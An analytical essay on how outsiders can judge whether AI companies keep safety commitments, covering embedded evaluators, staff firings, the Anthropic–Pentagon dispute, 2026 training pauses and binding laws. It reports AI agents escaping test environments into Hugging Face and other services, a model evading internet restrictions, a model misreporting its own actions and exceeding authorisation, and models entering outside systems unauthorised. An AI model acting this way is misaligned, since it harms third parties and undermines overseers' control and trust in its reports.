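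Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports OpenAI as saying that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

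Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforces on everyone or OpenAI looked for a rule they had broken. They could judge better if they knew whether the company had punished other employees for similar conduct in cases that didn't involve criticism of its safety work.

Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, because those staff can't see the evidence either. Wang said the message to them was that if they raised concerns, they could lose their jobs "without being told why". So fewer complaints from OpenAI's staff after October 2026 would not be good evidence that its safety work had improved.

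Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. About six weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, but gave it a smaller role than METR had proposed.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Embedded evaluators are meant to see what employees see without depending on the company for a salary. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model can't reveal.

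Evaluators also get very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days examining OpenAI's Astra model but got only four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

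### Accenture and the problem of independence

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed the idea. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic said the plan involved about 30,000 Accenture staff. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, those staff were to learn to use Claude and help Accenture's clients adopt it. In March 2026 Accenture also launched a security product that runs on Claude. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

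On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depends on what it finds.

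Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture directly breaks the condition about payment only if the amount depends on the findings. Anthropic says that governments or a shared fund should pay in the long run. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not mention the conflict.

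METR is more financially independent because it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence.

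Evaluators with no ties to AI companies would be hard to find, because the field consists of a few dozen organisations and people with the right expertise have usually worked with someone at one of those companies. It is more practical to ask what each evaluator would lose by publishing an unwelcome finding. Accenture could lose customers and a valuable partner, while METR could lose its access. That loss would be serious too, but METR could at least tell the public why it no longer had access, and it has no sales of Claude to protect.

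### What has happened since

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a finding the company might not have wanted. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own forecast.

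Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. She was an outsider using inside evidence to judge whether a company's promises had come into force. Earlier, outsiders mostly had to rely on what the company told them.

The arrangement also has limits. In the published report, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and METR disclosed that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing. Readers therefore can't judge whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

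OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks and different conditions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
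| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Goodfire's role is the hardest to distinguish from product development, since part of its job is to help OpenAI find and fix faults. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

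Apollo has negotiated the most useful protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem by saying nothing.

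Publication can also come late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a launch went ahead without the promised tests, because the company can no longer fix that.

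Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well as the staff they talk to. It also points out that the researchers from METR and Redwood Research had only six days in OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they gave much of it to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or lacked key details. Broader access would not have helped much without more people or more time to use it.

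All these pilots are too short to show whether OpenAI is committed to outside scrutiny. If Apollo began work when OpenAI announced the programme, its four-month pilot ends in mid-March 2027. OpenAI must then decide whether to renew, knowing what Apollo found. Renewing after an embarrassing report, with the same access or more, would be much better evidence of commitment than starting the programme was.

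Even good evaluators can only report what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems testers find.

### Which records would they need?

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors can receive versions of its models, source code, training data, records from its monitoring systems and technical documents. These are what someone needs to judge whether a model is safe. They are not enough to judge whether the company keeps its promises, because that depends on what managers decided and what they gave up. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators can follow the decisions about how it builds and deploys its models, and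 can verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. To do that, they would need records like these:

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| Did a team get the computing power it was promised? | Quarterly allocations, actual use, and every refused request with the reason |
| Did the money reach safety work? | Budgets, payments and the rules for labelling a project as safety |
| Did reassigned staff stay? | Dated staff lists, and the work they did before and after |
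| Did a launch date shorten the tests? | Earlier schedules, requests for more time, and the name of whoever refused them |
| Did anyone change an awkward result? | Raw results and every draft of the assessment |
| Does the company punish people for raising concerns? | Exit agreements, dismissal files and comparable cases |

Internal messages matter for several of these questions because managers may agree by chat to skip a test and write a formal justification afterwards. The lack of access to OpenAI's Slack is therefore a limitation. But full access would also show an evaluator private conversations and medical or family matters, so a search limited to particular decisions and dates would be more reasonable. Someone other than the managers under examination should run it.

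Evaluators also need records from before they arrived. A company that knows someone is watching may behave unusually well for four months, and evaluators can learn little from an allocation of 5% unless they know whether it was 2% or 10% the year before. They would need to handle dismissal files with particular care, since former employees may not want strangers reading theirs.

The company could keep most of this confidential. An evaluator who had read OpenAI's quarterly allocations for 2023 and 2024 could have published the percentage Superalignment received and how she calculated it, without revealing how many chips the company owned.

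## What companies did when keeping a commitment was expensive

Even without internal records, outsiders could follow several costly episodes in 2026 through court rulings, company statements and Anthropic's share prospectus. The same four questions help with each of them:

1. Had the company stated the commitment beforehand?
2. What did keeping it cost, and for how long?
3. Would self-interest alone explain what the company did?
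4. On what published condition did the restraint end?

A company that stops dangerous work without having promised to may be acting responsibly, but it isn't keeping a commitment, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether it will keep its other promises. The third question matters because almost any company would fix a fault that was about to get it sued. The fourth is easy to overlook. If a company says in advance what conditions must be met before it resumes, outsiders can later ask whether they were met. Otherwise they can't distinguish a company that solved the problem from one that resumed without solving it.

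### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and the two sides later negotiated over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove these limits from Claude's terms of use, and that the company refused.

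So the commitment existed before the demand. It was also narrow, since Anthropic objected to two uses and not to military work in general. The American military had already used Claude in classified systems, reportedly including during the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

In response, President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors, as well as its own staff, from using Claude on Pentagon work.

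### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was the smaller part of the cost. It equaled about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in the six months before signing, but just over 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which The Indian Express puts at $16.3 billion.

The designation did more damage. A contractor that uses Claude in government work now risks breaching its contract, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and some contractors may find it simpler to drop Claude. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars. No court has confirmed that figure, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing over the losses. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere.

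Anthropic could afford this sacrifice, which was large in dollars but modest for a company growing so fast. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times the figure a year earlier. When it listed its shares on 19 November, with one designation still in force, it raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price.

In February, nobody could have counted on the refusal paying for itself. If Anthropic's estimate of its losses is right, the refusal would have had to attract billions of dollars in new business to break even. Some customers probably admired it, and it may have helped Anthropic keep staff who would have resigned over autonomous weapons. The number of customers that brought in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026, but that period began five months before the refusal, and nothing in the reported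 figures links the growth to it.

Anthropic may not have foreseen such a severe penalty either, so the total is probably more than it knowingly risked. Its conduct since March is more informative, because it has kept refusing while knowing the penalty. This makes the refusal an installment cost, if Anthropic could have ended the penalty by giving in.

The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington found that it acted because Anthropic refused a specific contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. If so, accepting the term might have ended the dispute at any time since, and each month of refusal is new evidence of commitment. A federal judge in California found instead that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking out. If that is right, giving in might not have helped, and the company's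 continuing losses are weaker evidence of its commitment.

### The government's position and the litigation

The government's position has some merit. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the court that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its terms of use. Commanders can't easily plan around a supplier that may refuse. Many people would argue that an elected government, not a company, should choose among lawful uses of a weapon.

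Some of the government's evidence was weaker. Anthropic later resolved the problem with Claude's refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can also buy from someone else, but the designation went further and restricted what other companies could use. The appeals court nevertheless accepted that the Pentagon had no less restrictive option.

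The California judge struck down one of the two designations on 27 August, and on 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings concern different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law is about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the second covers "any person" who might interfere with one. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, which nobody had found in Anthropic's case.

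On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November the government urged the court to reject the request, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. As of 20 November the court hadn't decided. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

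If the ruling stands, it will affect other companies' promises too. The appeals court treated Anthropic's limits as a risk because the company might keep them when the military wanted them dropped, so the designation penalises a restriction for being durable. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the government might use the same law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company that adopts similar limits now knows it risks the same designation, so its refusal to drop them would be stronger evidence of a durable commitment than Anthropic's refusal was in February.

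Anthropic still has the two limits and has not published any condition under which it would drop them. If the dispute ends in a settlement, outsiders should compare the new contract with the original limits, because the contract could keep the terms "fully autonomous" and "mass surveillance" but define either one much more narrowly.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, then restored them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for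 two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI had already promised part of what it did after the intrusion, although it had not promised to pause. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human guidance, and it requires stronger safeguards for those models during development as well as before release. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. It then required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and much of that work stayed paused until it met the new standard. Outsiders have rarely been able to observe an if-then commitment like this taking effect.

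OpenAI also admitted that the condition had been met, although it presumably felt the same pressure to deny it that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model. The declaration had some commercial benefit, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. It also caused little delay, since OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later.

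### How much did the August pause cost?

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so even a few weeks' delay in selling the model would have been expensive.

The largest run restarted on 28 August. It had been on hold for at least ten days, and at most about six weeks, because OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the intrusion on 20 July. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so holding it back didn't prevent the launch on 3 September. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it. Interrupting a run can waste work already done, while postponing one leaves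 the chips free for something else. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout.

OpenAI's monitoring requirement is less conspicuous than its August and September pauses, which together lasted at most 25 days, but it may turn out to be more expensive. The company now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the computation a model does when it runs) being monitored. For a workload that runs all year, that would equal 73 days of its inference.

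That comparison is rough, because the overhead varies between workloads and doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing. But monitoring is a recurring expense that OpenAI will have an incentive to cut, and the company has published a figure to compare with later ones. If the overhead falls to 5%, OpenAI should be able to show whether its monitors have become more efficient or it is checking less.

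Keeping a safety commitment can also inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it initially limited the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. It described some of this friction as temporary, so outsiders should record when OpenAI removes it and what evidence the company gives for doing so.

The August pause had no clear condition for ending. OpenAI said that before starting the largest run it would validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", without saying how much evidence or who would assess it. Ten days later it restarted the run, saying that the new requirements were in place. They may well have been, but no outsider could have predicted from the August announcement when the run would restart.

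### The September pause

On 20 September a research model got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Three weeks earlier, the company had written that its work required a willingness to slow down when protections were insufficient. That statement is too vague to count as a promise to pause, but the broad pause was consistent with it.

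This time OpenAI published a condition for ending the pause. The pause would last until the company had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved, so it probably lost whatever it had spent on that model.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that extra red-teaming had found several more weaknesses, which it fixed before resuming. The 11 days in the headline seem to start from the incident, when OpenAI had stopped only one run, so the broader pause was probably a little shorter.

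A company that publishes a condition for resuming and then announces it has met it has behaved much better than one that simply resumes. But OpenAI did the tests, the repairs and the final assessment itself. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

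### The model OpenAI didn't release

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor did and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and acknowledged that "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

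The timing made the decision more expensive, because OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model and plans to train it further for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI therefore lost the October sales but kept most of its investment. Customers still got a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

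It is hard to say how much of this was a sacrifice for safety. A model that misreports what it has done is a bad product, especially for companies that want it to work unsupervised, so OpenAI might have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. But the model was less prone to "laziness" than its predecessor, and a company in a close race might have released it with a warning. Jain's reference to a trade-off suggests that some people at OpenAI saw a case for launching it.

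OpenAI referred to a bar but had not published the test score a model needed to meet it. That doesn't make the decision less sincere, but nobody could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise if it had released the model anyway.

OpenAI has since resumed the reinforcement learning it stopped on its frontier models in these months, including the largest run. It still has not released GPT-6.1 Astra, and the model involved in the September incident is not to resume training. On 1 September OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it has not said what happened to them.

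### Anthropic's paused work and delayed model

During security tests of Anthropic's Claude models, an error left a partner's testing environment connected to the internet, and the models entered outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic then suspended some of the cybersecurity tests it runs before releasing a model. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. In a statement on 31 August, Anthropic put the interruption at several weeks.

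Product teams stopped developing new features, and some engineers moved to security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is better than setting a fixed return date, because a team can't leave before it finishes the security work. It would be better still if outsiders knew the criteria.

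Anthropic had not promised any of this, and six months earlier it had removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so in August it did more than its policy clearly required. It also acted at an awkward time. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this slow by the company's standards and says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others during those months.

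Testing models for hacking ability is itself a safety measure, so suspending the tests is an odd kind of restraint. It delays the launch and costs the company money if the launch has to wait for the tests. Otherwise, it saves time and leaves everyone knowing less about the model. An outsider should therefore ask whether the tests had restarted before Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 in late September, or what had replaced them.

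According to the prospectus, Anthropic separately delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the filing, the company did this to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights and intellectual property, though some headlines described the delay as a halt to training.

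A month's delay can be expensive for a company growing this fast. If all of Anthropic's growth came from new models, and the delay put its revenue a month behind, then at a growth rate of 45% a quarter, revenue would be about 12% lower. On third-quarter figures, that is roughly $2 billion per quarter. This estimate is probably too high, since existing models also attract new customers, but even a tenth of it would equal the value of the whole Pentagon contract every quarter.

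Self-interest could still explain the delay. To use invented figures, if a theft of its model weights would cost Anthropic $50 billion and the new safeguards made one 5 percentage points less likely, the safeguards would be worth $2.5 billion to the company, before counting any benefit to the public. Anthropic had also promised to protect its weights, and the delay doesn't show whether the promise or the commercial interest mattered more.

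Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and put it behind its competitors. A prospectus lists almost every conceivable risk, so the warning isn't an estimate of what the delay cost. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he takes it to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic may write this way for investors and behave differently. But the wording also gives shareholders a reason to object if Anthropic later pauses alone for a long time.

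### The four answers for each episode

| Episode | Stated beforehand? | Cost and duration | Would self-interest explain it? | Published condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | Yes, in its terms of use | A $200 million contract and, on its own estimate, billions in other business; since February 2026 | Unlikely | None; the limits remain |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly, for models that might be Critical | Two weeks of some training; the largest run held until 28 August | Mostly | "More evidence of alignment", with no measure |
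| OpenAI's September pause | Only a general willingness to slow down | Up to 11 days of work on its most capable models, and one abandoned model | Mostly | Gap fixed and more red-teaming done; OpenAI judged both |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Only an unspecified bar | The October launch; most of the investment kept | Partly | None |
| Anthropic suspends tests and training environments | No | Several weeks, and delayed product features | Mostly | Criteria for reassigned teams, not published in detail |
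| Anthropic delays a new model | It had promised to protect weights, but not to delay | More than a month | Possibly all of it | Stronger safeguards against theft, with no measure |

### Liability, security or public pressure?

Public pressure was intense in these months. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the pauses. Fortune also describes the two companies as competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. That would explain why the pauses were well publicised and short.

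According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described its measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models became more capable, and denied that it was only responding to one embarrassment. Any company would prefer that explanation, but it has some support, because OpenAI also restricted work on Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

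Publicity is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delayed training. The company disclosed the delay in a prospectus in October, as a risk to investors, when it could have announced it in August and won praise.

Legal liability is a better explanation for much of OpenAI's conduct. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and the Federal Trade Commission was making its own inquiries. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position would want to prevent another incident even if it had no interest in safety. Liability also gave OpenAI a reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its test results showed that the model exceeded its authority, and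 future plaintiffs could have used them as strong evidence against the company if it had released the model anyway.

Security is the simplest explanation for the pauses. A company whose agents can get out of its research systems has lost control of its own computers, and those agents might also damage its code or expose its secrets. Stopping until someone has found the flaw is ordinary engineering, and many companies that have never promised anything about AI would do the same after a serious breach.

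The formula for updating on a kept promise shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose a committed company would pause after such an incident 98% of the time, and a company that cared only about its own interests would do so 90% of the time. For an observer who began with even odds, the pause raises the chance that the company is committed from 50% to only 52%. Now suppose a committed company would refuse the Pentagon 80% of the time and a self-interested one 20% of the time. The refusal raises the chance from 50% to 80%. These percentages are guesses, but the refusal does seem to be stronger evidence than the pause, because none of the three rival explanations fits it well. Refusing exposed Anthropic to legal trouble, did not make anyone's computers safer, and went against the strongest pressure, which came from the government.

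The refusal is good evidence about the two limits it concerned, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model while its competitors continued. Anthropic can limit what customers do and still build better models and sell them to everyone else, whereas a long pause would put its whole business at risk.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the more useful precedent for that question, because OpenAI gave up a launch over its own test results. Outsiders could also check whether OpenAI keeps to the same standard. OpenAI intends to train the same underlying model further and presumably to sell the result. When it does, it could publish how often the new version misreports its actions and exceeds its authority, next to the figures for the version it rejected. If OpenAI releases a new version that does no better, it will have lowered its standard for release.

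## How far law, ownership and securities filings bind a company

The managers who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and refused the Pentagon could have decided otherwise, and they can still change their minds. Laws and ownership rules can take some of these decisions away from managers, and securities law can make it expensive to misdescribe those decisions. How tightly each of these binds a company depends on who can undo it, how quickly, whether the public would notice, and what the penalty would be.

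### A law that enforces the company's own rules

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

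However, the company still writes the framework and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking its own rules but not for loosening them beforehand. On a literal reading, a company could drop its requirement for six weeks of outside testing, launch the next day and publish its reasons weeks later.

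The fine is also tiny for these companies. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. A single fine wouldn't deter a company from launching early if doing so were worth $50 million, even if the company were certain to pay. A lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent, because the attorney general could obtain internal messages about why managers had skipped a test.

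In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for hacking. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards in case such a model itself misbehaved, for instance by deceiving its developers, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

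OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and ran the tests that determined whether it applied, though it may have intended its reading from the start. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

### Other laws, and the accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but has higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Audits are needed because a regulator can't tell from a company's publications alone whether the company follows its framework.

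The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. On Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone, that would be about $1 billion. A company that expected to gain $50 million from a breach would have reason to comply if it thought it had more than a 5% chance of paying a fine of that size. Rewriting its own safety policy would not change its duties under the Act. How much these powers matter will depend on whether the Commission uses them against companies that it also wants to invest in Europe.

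The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. Reuters reported at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation may end without a finding or any action. But the FTC can turn a voluntary promise into something closer to a legal duty. In 2012 it imposed an order on Facebook over broken privacy promises, though it took until 2019 for Facebook to agree to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

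| Device | Who can loosen it | How quickly and publicly | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company, by rewriting its framework; lawmakers, by changing the law | The company at any time, with its reasons public within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | The Act applies from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
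| Illinois's audit requirement | Lawmakers | By public legislation; audits start in 2028 | Depends on how the state enforces it |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Slowly and in public | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| An FTC order, if the inquiry leads to one | The agency or a court | Usually after many years, in public | Fines for each violation of the order |
| White House accord | Any company that signed it | At once, with no duty to announce it | None fixed in advance |

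Congress could also override the state laws with a federal one, and the companies would then have to follow whatever replaced them.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest device in the table. All six signatories have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December, but a company that fails to do so will not have broken any law. It might still anger the president, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic showed how much the government can hurt a company without any enforcement clause. But that kind of penalty depends on what the administration wants, so a company could break the accord and stay on good terms with the administration, or keep it and be punished for something else.

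### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Laws limit a company from outside, and ownership rules determine who within it makes the final decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

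This status permits directors to sacrifice profit for safety more than it requires them to. If shareholders sue, directors have a good defence whether they chose safety over profit or chose profit after weighing both. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, but members of the public can't. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need only hold shares worth $2 million between them, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. They would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, or made a decision no sensible person would approve.

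Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give the company's stated purpose more force. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as the company's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation form. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this power was to phase in at certain dates and funding milestones.

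The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could replace its four directors with people who would dismiss him. It wouldn't need public shareholders' support, because it is the only holder of its class of share. A listed company must report a director's departure within four business days, so the public would soon know.

The trust's board majority has been less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, as of 7 October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. Amodei would therefore have decided any split between the trust's three directors and the other three. The new charter that came with the listing may have changed the tie-break rule, but the trust would still need a director in its fourth seat to have a majority.

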